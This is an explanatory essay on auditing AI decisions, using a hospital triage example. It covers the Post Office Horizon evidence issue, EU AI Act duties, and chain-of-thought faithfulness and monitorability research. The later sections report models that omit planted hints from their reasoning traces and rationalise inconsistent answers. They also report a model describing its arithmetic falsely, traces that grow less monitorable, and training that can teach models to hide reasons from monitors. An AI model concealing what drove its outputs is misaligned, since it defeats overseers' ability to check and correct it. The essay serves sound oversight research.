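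In December 2019 the High Court judge Mr Justice Fraser concluded that errors in the Post Office's Horizon software could have caused apparent shortfalls. If a program recorded a £2,000 cash delivery twice, for example, the branch would seem to be £2,000 short, and the sub-postmaster would see only that the totals did not match. Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?* explains that sub-postmasters could not readily observe or identify the effects of Horizon's actual bugs either.

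The law made this worse. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred computer-produced documents from evidence unless someone showed that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing the section, and the Post Office had also argued for repeal. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Solicitors Journal cites Paul Marshall's argument that the Commission wrongly assumed that operators can see most computer errors and that most errors come from what operators enter.

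A defendant could in theory rebut the presumption, but only with evidence of a fault, which the Post Office had. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office knew of bugs that a sub-postmaster would not notice and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. The defendants could blame the computer but had no way to prove it was at fault.

The Post Office prosecuted people whose Horizon accounts showed a shortfall. Errors may be far more common among those accounts than among all accounts, so evidence that Horizon was usually right would have been a poor answer to the people prosecuted. The same is true of complaints at the hospital. Suppose 50 of the patients whom the sealed model sends home each year come back seriously ill. Of these, 20 needed admission the first time, and 30 developed something new. Even if the model is wrong in only 0.1% of all its decisions, a hospital that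 dismissed these patients' complaints on that basis would be wrong about 40% of them.

Parliament quashed the remaining Horizon convictions in 2024 but left the presumption in place. On 21 January 2025 the government opened a 12-week call for evidence on whether to change it. In its announcement, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice blamed the miscarriages of justice on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. It argued that no change to the presumption could stop someone from misleading a court, and that making prosecutors prove that every device works could slow cases down. It also accepted that a change could help defendants question computer evidence and put more of the burden on whoever supplies it. That concession matters because the presumption made the Post Office's silence more effective, and a prosecutor who has to show that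 a system works will find it harder to keep quiet about its known bugs.

Reform seems to have stalled. In September 2026 the official page for the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) still listed the call for evidence as closed, and the government does not appear to have published a response. AI is meanwhile producing more of the evidence. In its submission to the call, the research group Probable Futures mentions software that identifies suspects and generative AI that writes witness statements, and argues that both section 69 and the presumption are out of date for systems whose outputs are uncertain.

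AI may also help decide which evidence a defendant sees. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* describes plans for police to use AI to sort and summarise investigation material, which exceeds four million documents in the average fraud case. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* gives the example of a harmless-looking email that helps the defence only when read in the context of the whole case. If the software ranks the email as irrelevant, the reason may lie in a private company's training data or ranking method, which even the prosecutor may be unable to examine. The defendant is even worse off, because it is hard to contest the omission of a document nobody has mentioned.

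### Finding out who is responsible

A success rate shows how often a system's outputs are wrong, but not who was responsible for each error. Suppose a hospital sent home a patient on its system's recommendation, and the patient should have stayed. A nurse may have mistyped the temperature, or the supplier may have set the threshold for admission too high. The manager may have used the system for patients much older than those it was tested on. Or the doctor may have seen that the patient was getting worse and accepted the output anyway. Each of these would count as one wrong discharge in the annual total, but they involve different people and need different fixes.

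Most of the evidence for telling them apart is in ordinary records, such as the event log, the supplier's test reports and the doctor's notes. An investigator can discover that a nurse typed 36.8 instead of 38.6 without tracing the network's arithmetic. But the records have to exist. If the supplier has replaced the model since Tuesday without keeping a copy, nobody can rerun the case with the correct temperature to see whether the mistake changed the result.

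Investigators are still establishing who was responsible for the Horizon prosecutions. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that a police investigation is continuing and that the solicitors' regulator has referred a former general counsel of the Post Office over an allegation that she failed to cooperate fully with the public inquiry's request for oral evidence. The inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, could not compel her to testify because she lives abroad, but he said he could compare her written statement with documents from the time. Such documents can show who knew about a fault and when, which the software's records may not.

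### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act requires the systems it classes as high-risk, including those for emergency patient triage, to be both auditable and reliable. Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 13 requires it to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its outputs and use them properly, and to come with instructions that state its accuracy and known limits. Article 15 requires it to perform consistently and to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy percentage, so the hospital would still need to work out its own limit on errors.

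Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation when a significant decision based on a listed high-risk system harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must Clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This might not require a full account of the network's computation. The patient from Tuesday night could reasonably expect to learn that the system recommended discharge, which readings it used, and whether a doctor reviewed the result. The patient could then point out a wrong temperature.

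The EU has postponed much of this. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The postponed duties include those in Articles 12, 13 and 15. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so a hospital should not assume that the delay covers it. Until the duties apply, the hospital can write the same requirements into its contract with the supplier.

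### The case for readable models in medicine

Some philosophers argue that readable models may be better for patients even when they are less accurate. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) uses London's phrase to argue against him that a preference for accurate but opaque systems may itself be a "lethal prejudice". A correct output helps a patient only if a doctor understands it and acts on it. Doctors may reject a system they find opaque, particularly after seeing it make a mistake, even when following it would give better results. The paper also cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who disputes that readable models have to be less accurate.

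The hospital's figures show how this could happen. Doctors working alone would wrongly send home 60 of the 20,000 patients, while the sealed model would wrongly send home 20. If errors were spread evenly and the doctors followed the sealed model for half the patients and ignored it for the rest, the hospital could expect 10 + 30 = 40 wrong discharges. A readable model with 30 errors a year would do better if the doctors always followed it. The points score, with 1,000 errors, would do far worse even if they trusted it completely.

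A defender of accuracy can reply that London's test applies to this argument too. To find out whether doctors do better with a readable model, the hospital has to measure patients' outcomes with each system in use. Readability could also do harm if a convincing reason led doctors to accept a wrong answer. And if doctors are ignoring good advice, showing them the sealed model's record may be better than accepting ten more errors a year. Hatherley and colleagues answer that developers may have to accommodate the doctors' preference to get their systems used, even if it is a prejudice. This is a sensible reason to choose a readable model for doctors who will not use the sealed one, but it no longer applies if they change their minds.

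### Explanations produced after the fact

A hospital that already has an opaque model could add a tool that explains its outputs afterwards, such as LIME or a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Critics object that these tools only approximate what the model did. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) reports some of the evidence against the tools. In one study, explanation tools gave reassuring explanations of untrained models. In another, explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones. Other studies found that explanations sometimes made people rely too heavily on a system, or worsened the combined performance of people and AI.

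Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without being an exact copy of the computation. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match how they reached their conclusions. The paper cites a study in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they had saliency maps, and were more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. The paper also suggests ways to limit overreliance, such as making doctors record their own judgement before they see the system's.

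The radiology result is good evidence that the maps helped with that task, but it does not extend to every use of an explanation. A footnote in the paper describes a manager who rejects a proposal and cites the budget, although the real reason is fear of losing status. The budget may be a good reason, but finding more money would not change the decision. Similarly, if the patient from Tuesday night learns from an explanation tool that a normal temperature led to discharge, the patient will expect a corrected temperature to affect the decision. If the model relied on something else, the correction may change nothing, and the patient will have contested the wrong point. The hospital can check by running the case again with the corrected temperature, provided it has kept the model.

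Doctors may also want something simpler than an explanation of how the model works. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a team that gave clinicians an AI system's predictions of cerebral palsy without explanations, to see what they would ask for. One specialist wanted to compare the system's prediction with her own judgement, though the developers had expected questions about how the system worked. When three clinicians disagreed about another case, the one who saw signs of the condition went to the part of the recording where she had noticed them, and the group compared their observations with what the system had detected. This is one small case study, but it suggests that explanations are most useful to doctors when they point to something in the patient that doctors can check.

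### When a system almost never errs

If the hospital acquired a system that was 99.995% reliable and made one wrong discharge a year, having doctors read its reasoning before every decision would no longer be worth nine hours of their time a day. They would be looking for a single error a year and might miss it.

Looking for hidden faults would still be worthwhile. If the laboratory changed the units of a blood test and wrong discharges rose to five a year, the hospital could take months to recognise the change. Someone who knew which measurements the system used could stop the system on the day the laboratory announced the new units. Inspection may also provide evidence about failure rates too low to measure by counting errors.

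People need to be able to contest decisions and assign responsibility whatever the error rate. The one patient wrongly sent home each year has as strong a claim to an answer as any of the 1,000 whom the points score sends home. A patient who is still in the building and thinks the decision is wrong needs another doctor to examine them, with the system's readings available to check, more urgently than they need an explanation.

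## Testing whether the stated reasoning produced the output

Suppose the supplier replaces the sealed model with a language model that writes a reasoning trace before each "admit" or "home". The doctor on duty can now read a paragraph about the patient's pulse, temperature and history. Even if the reasoning is medically sound, it may not describe what led to the output, and the doctor can't tell from reading alone. Researchers test this by changing something in the prompt or the trace and checking how the answer responds.

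Many researchers appear to skip this check. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) classified 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and found that 21.7% relied on the trace as an account of the model's computation, either in their method or in an argument that a system was safe. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the papers from excerpts.

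### Two routes to the answer

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and each token depends on everything before it. When the model writes "home", its input includes both the patient's record and its own trace, so the record can affect the answer either directly or through the trace. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes the naive picture as a single chain from question to trace to answer, and treats one of the early experiments as a test that rejected it. Training does little to prevent the record from affecting the answer directly. Young (2026) points out in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* that rewards that depend only on the final answer put no direct pressure on the quality of the trace.

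Barez and colleagues require a faithful trace to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they led to the answer. It does not have to list every operation in the network. Suppose the trace reads "pulse 96, temperature 36.8, no fever, so home". The temperature is causally relevant if changing that line could change the answer. The answer depends on the trace if those lines led to it, and the trace is complete if it leaves out nothing important. If a note in the record, "GP thinks this is anxiety", had changed the decision, the trace would be incomplete.

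They add a fourth condition, soundness, meaning that the reasoning meets the standards of logic or of the field. They concede that it is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. A trace can therefore be faithful when the output is wrong, or unfaithful when the output is correct. For example, a model might send home a patient with a serious infection, and its trace might accurately report that it took a normal temperature as proof that there was no infection. A doctor who reads the trace in time can see the mistake.

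A right answer can also come with a false account of how the model reached it. Barez and colleagues describe a study of the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it worked out sums such as 36 + 59. The model combined addition with something like a memorised table for numbers of about that size. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

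### Inserting a hint

The oldest of these tests comes from Turpin and colleagues (2023), who biased the prompt, for example by always putting the right option in the same position in multiple-choice questions, and checked whether the traces mentioned the bias. In the Anthropic study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) put an answer directly into the prompt, such as "the answer is C", as Barez and colleagues report. The models usually chose the suggested answer, though they often chose a different one without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

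The hospital could run the same test with the note about anxiety. Suppose it runs 200 old records twice, with and without the note, and the note changes the answer from "admit" to "home" in 40 of them. If the trace mentions the note in 10 of those 40 records, the acknowledgement rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. The other 160 records don't count because the note had no visible effect on the answer.

Some of the 40 changes may be due to chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If 10 answers would have changed on a second run without any note, the note accounts for only about 30 of the changes, and the rate could be as high as 10 ÷ 30, or 33%. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) released a filter that makes such estimates less sensitive to cases where this kind of random variation dominates.

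When a hint changes the answer and the trace never mentions it, the trace has left out a cause. A mention is weaker evidence that the trace is faithful, because the trace can still misdescribe the hint's role. The test also can't measure how often traces are unfaithful for ordinary patients, whose records contain no planted note.

Two larger studies suggest that whether a model acknowledges a hint depends on where people look for the acknowledgement and how the hint arrives. Young gave misleading hints to 12 models with published weights and analyzed the trace separately from the visible answer. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Words connected with the hint appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of these cases, and in neither the trace nor the answer in 11.8%. A doctor who saw only the answer would therefore have found no sign of the hint in about two-thirds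 of the cases. The trace figures may overstate how often models acknowledged the hint, because the keywords included "source" and "pattern", which can appear in a long trace for other reasons.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, tested 15 models with cues about a user's preferences, such as political leanings. When an answer followed the cue, they checked whether the reasoning trace stated the decision to tailor the answer. On every model, traces stated this less often when the cue came from a software tool, such as an email search, than when the same words were in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The study used preferences rather than medical notes, but the hospital's model would probably get the GP's note by searching the patient's records, so the hospital should plant test notes in those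 records as well.

### Corrupting a step

A second kind of test changes the trace but not the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced one sentence of a trace with a plausible mistake, let the model continue from there, and compared the final answer with the original. In the hospital, a tester could change "temperature 36.8" to "temperature 39.5" in the trace while the record still read 36.8. If the answer switches to "admit", the model was using that line. If it stays at "home", the model may not have been using the line, or it may have taken the temperature from the record instead.

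A yes-or-no result misses smaller effects. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Loffgren and colleagues corrupt individual steps and measure how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. According to Young, they found that steps lose influence after a point 70 to 85% of the way through the trace. The closing lines, where a busy doctor might look for the conclusion, may therefore affect the answer least.

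An unchanged answer can also mean that the model corrected the error without writing down the correction. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 centimetres. It writes that the longest side is 16, but a few lines later adds 13, the correct length, to the other two sides. Using the first figure would give a perimeter of 33 centimetres, but the model correctly answers 30, so the written steps alone did not produce the answer.

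A changed answer shows that the trace has some influence, but the GP's note could have influenced the answer too, so the reasons in the trace may not be the only ones. Lanham and colleagues say that each of their tests can rule out one kind of failure, but that none is conclusive evidence of faithfulness.

### Injecting a key fact and comparing the traces

Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie (2026), in *Correct but Incomplete*, adapted Chen's hint to study traces that look sound. They gave 450 questions in science, arithmetic and general knowledge to six models with published weights. Each model answered once without help and once with the correct answer in the prompt, presented as the user's guess. The guess raised accuracy by 2.6 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of question.

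They then took 30 cases per model in which a wrong answer became right after the guess appeared, and read all 180 traces. Of these, 173 left out the guess (90% to 100% per model). About half of those 173 set out a valid derivation of the answer (36% to 59% per model), which would have satisfied a reader checking the logic. In the hospital, such a trace would give good medical reasons for sending a patient home when the GP's note had changed the decision.

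The study has weaknesses beyond its size and its single labeller. On the yes-or-no questions, every model scored below the 50% expected by chance without the guess, and one scored 10%. Some of those failures were probably errors other than a wrong choice, such as an answer in the wrong format. An extra line in the prompt might fix such errors even if the model doesn't rely on the guess. A control with an irrelevant line in place of the guess would help separate this effect from reliance on the guess. Richards and colleagues claim only that correct but incomplete traces exist, and say that no current method can measure how common they are on ordinary questions.

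### Asking the question both ways round

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions between models' answers without planting anything in the prompts. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions where the right answer is yes to one and no to the other, such as whether a river lies south of a salt flat and whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Each model answered every question ten times.

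A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model had to be right at least 50 percentage points more often on one version than on the other. It had to lean towards yes or no across all questions of that type. That lean also had to point to the wrong answer on the version it did worse on.

For example, the researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, in Argentina. The model answered no in 198 of 200 runs, with correct reasoning about hemispheres. When they reversed the question, it still answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those runs, its stated reason was that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents. Each trace seems reasonable on its own, and a reader can see the fault only by comparing the two.

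The highest rate was 13.49% of pairs, for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small budget for extended reasoning. Accuracy alone did not explain the rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning was about as accurate as the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its rate was four times as high (1.84% against 0.45%).

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that changing the wording might instead change which facts the model recalls, and that the answer might then follow faithfully from those facts. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the bias in the model's internal activity before the reasoning began. The measured rate also depends heavily on the method. An earlier version of *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* put DeepSeek-R1 at 5.3%, about fourteen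 times the later figure. Still, the test is a good one for a hospital to copy, because it can ask whether patient A is more urgent than patient B, and then the reverse, without putting false notes in anyone's record.

### What the faithfulness scores measure

Faithfulness tests usually can't be checked against a known answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) notes that no gold-standard measure exists when a model's underlying reasoning is unknown, so the existing measures are proxies. Human judges can't supply the standard because they can't see the underlying reasoning either. At best, they can mark traces that look unfaithful, and the traces in *Correct but Incomplete* would often look faithful even to a careful reader.

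Studies comparing measures of faithfulness have had discouraging results. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated eleven ways of detecting unfaithful traces and found the task harder with more advanced models and in fields that need a lot of knowledge, which would include medicine. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared automatic scores with human labels and concluded, in the words of its subtitle, that detection "fails where models are wrong", which is when a hospital would most want a warning.

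Two measures can disagree about which of two models is more faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models already ranked by how often they mentioned what had influenced them. A second measure used how far the answer shifts when the trace is missing, on the theory that a faithful trace should affect the answer more. It ranked the models in the opposite order. The paper concludes that the second measure is unreliable on its own, but that conclusion assumes that mentioning an influence is the right standard for faithfulness.

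Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute that assumption, arguing that a hint can influence the answer through the trace without appearing in it. For example, the GP's note might lead the model to focus on the normal temperature and pass over the raised pulse. The trace would give the normal temperature as the reason, and that reason really would produce the answer, even though the trace never mentions the note.

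Zaman and Srivastava test for this with causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Roughly, a tester could take the trace that the model wrote with the note, attach it to the record without the note, and ask for an answer. If the answer is still "home", the note influenced the answer through the trace. They found that hints can affect answers through the trace even when the trace doesn't mention them. They claim that a missing mention is not enough to prove a trace unfaithful, but not that all traces are faithful.

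The person or program that scores the traces also affects the result. Young reports that the choice of classifier alone can shift measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points, about twice the gap between Chen's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Gema and colleagues scored every trace with two language models and found that the main comparisons held, but the absolute rates and some rankings changed.

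Chen's 25% and 39% are therefore best read as rates of mentioning a planted hint, and the rates of 90% and above in Richards's study as rates of omitting one. They don't mean that three-quarters of Claude's traces were false, and they are weak evidence about traces on ordinary questions. They do show that we can't assume a trace lists everything that mattered. A patient who wants to contest the decision needs to know about the GP's note, however it influenced the outcome.

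### Catching a behaviour without a complete account

Someone reading a trace to catch one kind of behaviour may not need a complete account of the computation. Researchers call a behaviour monitorable if a reader, human or machine, can detect it from the trace or response more accurately than a simple baseline would. Faithfulness is a relation between the trace and the computation, whereas monitorability also depends on who is reading and what they are looking for.

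The best evidence that the two differ comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), a paper by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. The paper treats a model's reasoning trace as a scratchpad. A model has little need to write down a hint as simple as "the answer is A", but it may need the trace if using the hint takes several steps.

METR first repeated an Anthropic hint test and found the same low rate of hint disclosure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and paired them with mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. One clue was an email exchange containing a riddle, with an instruction to add 4 to the solution. Among 21,272 traces in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three that plausibly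 neither mentioned the clue nor showed how the model worked it out.

This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. A model that worked through the riddle while attributing the numbers to a dream would count as faithful, because its steps are visible. When METR asked only whether the trace mentioned the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with difficult clues. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues at all.

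METR then had another language model read the traces, without seeing the clues, and decide whether each answer had come from a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the traces that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. The traces often didn't mention the simplest clues, but the detection rate for these was still about 99%, presumably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without the working to support it.

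A detector this good would still raise many false alarms in the hospital. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 discharge decisions a year rest on something improper, like the GP's note. The detector would catch about 199 of them and also flag 3.8% of the other 19,800, which is about 752. Only about one flag in five would be correct. The detector might do worse in the hospital, because "normal readings, so home" needs hardly any working, so a lack of working would not show that the decision rested on something else.

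OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes a broader set of tests, of three kinds. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) later used them on 12 models. In all three kinds, a monitor reads the trace but not the final answer. In intervention tests, the monitor tries to identify an outside influence on the response, as in the hint experiments. In process tests, it tries to identify which steps the model needed, such as the theorems it applied. In outcome-property tests, it tries to predict some feature of the final response. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

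Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a simpler measure in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. A language model scores each trace for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Several of the most advanced models scored highly. However, a trace that gives a valid derivation but omits the user's guess could also score highly on both, so high scores don't rule out the problem described in *Correct but Incomplete*. Emmons and colleagues say their method can't replace tests against models that are trying to evade a monitor.

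A monitor can also fail when it has all the information it needs. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked a panel of three language models to grade analyses of security flaws in computer code. The panel saw the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. For one model's analyses, the panel's grades matched the human experts' 42% of the time, while giving every analysis the most common grade would have matched 53%. The panel once unanimously accepted an argument that was wrong about how the code measured the length of a piece of text.

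In their second study, a monitor correctly identified the answers that a hint had changed, but so did a rule that used only the final answer. The monitor's success therefore didn't show whether the traces were faithful, or even whether they had helped the monitor. A supplier that advertises a "monitored" system should have to say which behaviour the monitor detects, how often, and how much worse it does without the trace. Testing whether human readers catch errors in traces requires separate experiments.

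### What developers disclose

METR's argument works only while models need to write their reasoning down, and the newest models seem to need this less. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what three leading developers had published by October 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and said that the set of tasks the model can complete without any written reasoning "is greatly expanded". These changes weaken the case for treating METR's 2025 results as a guide to current models.

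Google DeepMind said its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, was "more challenging" to monitor than earlier ones, but that its traces were still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its most powerful models. Press reports attributed Astra's decline to a design that allows more reasoning between written tokens, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

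Davies and Bearman want developers to report five things regularly. Qualified outsiders should have access to raw traces and the relevant details of the model's design, because without the traces nobody can repeat the other measurements. Developers should also publish scores for how readable and how faithful the traces are, the share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor, and how much better the monitor does with the trace than without it. No developer had reported all five, but each had been reported by at least one developer.

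These disclosures are voluntary and rest mostly on private tests that outsiders can't repeat or compare between companies. OpenAI's report on Astra does show that a developer will sometimes publish an unfavourable result. But OpenAI released the model anyway, which Davies and Bearman take as a sign that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

Developers can also make traces less informative by training on them. If training penalises a model for writing that it will follow the GP's note, the model may learn to omit that sentence but still follow the note. A hospital buying a system with readable traces should therefore ask whether the supplier trained the model on the content of its traces, and repeat its own hint tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

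### Models whose readable form is the computation

All these tests are necessary because the trace and the computation are different things. Cynthia Rudin's alternative is to use a model whose readable form is the computation itself, such as the hospital's points score or the more powerful additive pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built. The case for such models over explanations of opaque ones is that an explanation that doesn't fully match a network will be wrong for some patients, and the doctor won't know which. If it did match for every patient, it would amount to a second copy of the network, and the hospital could discard the original.

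A readable model gives the doctor an exact account of each output. A doctor who corrects the temperature on the card and adds up the points again gets the answer the system would have given, so a patient who contests the temperature is contesting an input the system used. The GP's note can't secretly influence the result, because the card has no line for it.

None of this guarantees that the card is right, since the points score makes 1,000 errors a year. A readable form also becomes less useful as it gets longer. A doctor can check forty questions, but could check a list of ten thousand rules only in principle.

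The approach works best when the inputs are a small number of measurements that each mean something to a doctor. It is much harder to apply to an X-ray, where a single pixel means nothing, or to pages of free-text notes. Language models are useful for such notes because they can handle wording that nobody anticipated, but they have far too many weights for anyone to read as a rule.

The hospital could use a language model to extract the six measurements from the notes and the published card to turn them into a decision. Only the extraction would then be opaque, and a nurse could check each figure against the notes. But this would be no more reliable than the card, and it would leave out anything in the notes that the card ignores.

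Richards and colleagues favour a related idea for tasks that no card can cover. An AI agent can break a task into searches, calculations and calls to other software, and the system records each one as it happens. Richards and colleagues call these records constructive traces and argue that the traces set a minimum level of faithfulness, because the recorded steps took place. They also call the traces "causal by design", which is too strong. A log can show that the agent looked up a blood test and got a result, but the agent might have ignored the result when it chose "home". The hospital can test this by changing the blood result that the search returns and running the case again.

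## Testing whether people who read the reasoning catch errors

Even a faithful trace prevents a wrong discharge only if the doctor reading it notices the mistake and overrules the system. Many organisations depend on people to do this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Researchers can measure how well people catch errors by giving them a mix of right and wrong outputs, with or without the reasoning, and recording which they accept.

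### Review as a filter

A reviewer's performance depends on two rates. One is the share of right outputs that the reviewer accepts. The other is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts as right. A doctor who accepts everything scores 100% on both and changes nothing. A doctor who tosses a coin scores 50% on both and stops half the wrong discharges, but also half the right ones, so the outputs that get through are no more reliable than before. In general:

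odds that an accepted output is right = odds before review × (acceptance rate for right outputs ÷ false acceptance rate)

At 99% reliability, the odds that an output is right are 99 to 1 before review. If the doctor accepts 90% of right outputs and 45% of wrong ones, the odds for an accepted output double to 198 to 1, or about 99.5% reliability. Review raises reliability only if the doctor rejects a larger share of wrong outputs than of right ones.

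The formula covers only the outputs that the doctor accepts, so someone still has to re-examine the patients whose outputs the doctor rejects. Reversing the rejected outputs instead would be much riskier. If 200 of 20,000 outputs were wrong and the doctor caught 90 of them, reversal would reduce the total number of errors only if the doctor also rejected fewer than 90 of the 19,800 right ones.

A reviewer's overall accuracy can hide a failure to catch errors. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Justified or Just Convincing?* that someone who blindly accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time. A useful experiment therefore has to report results separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

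### An experiment with half the answers wrong

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) did this for reasoning traces in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

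The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer that another model had written afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer. The summary matters because, according to the paper, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users summaries rather than full traces.

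| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

The false acceptance rates in the table are calculated from two figures in the paper: the share of right answers that people accepted, and the share of accepted answers that were right. Half the answers were wrong, so the rate for the full trace is 0.760 × 0.421 ÷ 0.579 = 0.553. The paper also gives the rates directly, and they differ slightly: 54.2% with the answer alone, 54.0% with the trace and 46.9% with arguments for and against. On either set of figures, the trace made almost no difference to how often people accepted a wrong answer.

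Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. This describes the one-sided arguments better than the traces. Nearly all the extra answers that people accepted with a trace were right, and people who saw a trace judged answers as accurately as those who saw both sides. The paper also claims that traces increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But false trust was lower with the trace (41.9%) than with the answer alone (47.3%), which had the highest rate of the five conditions. The results do support the narrower criticism that traces helped people recognise right answers but not wrong ones, which the hospital is paying the doctor to find.

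Few of these differences are statistically robust. The paper's main analysis compares each condition only with the one that showed arguments for and against. People who saw the trace did not differ significantly from that group on wrong answers accepted (p = 0.14), right answers accepted (p = 0.07) or overall accuracy (p = 0.93). The two significant differences were that people who saw both sides judged more accurately than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.03) and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw a one-sided argument (p = 0.02). But simpler comparisons in the same appendix give intervals that include zero for both differences.

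The paper doesn't statistically compare showing the trace with showing the answer alone. With the trace, people accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers (95% interval 2 to 28), based on a rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent. For wrong answers, the interval runs from 14 points fewer accepted to 14 points more. The true intervals are probably wider, because each person made several judgements and everyone saw the same four problems among their eight. An experiment of this size can't rule out that traces make people noticeably worse at rejecting wrong answers.

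The participants' own ratings are better evidence of persuasion. After each problem, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When they said it had, they accepted 87% of the answers, and the paper's figures imply a false acceptance rate of about 84%, compared with about 22% when they said it hadn't. A doctor's feeling of having understood the trace is therefore a poor reason to sign the discharge, although some of the gap may arise because people who have already decided that an answer is right are more inclined to call the reasoning helpful.

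### What the reader already knows

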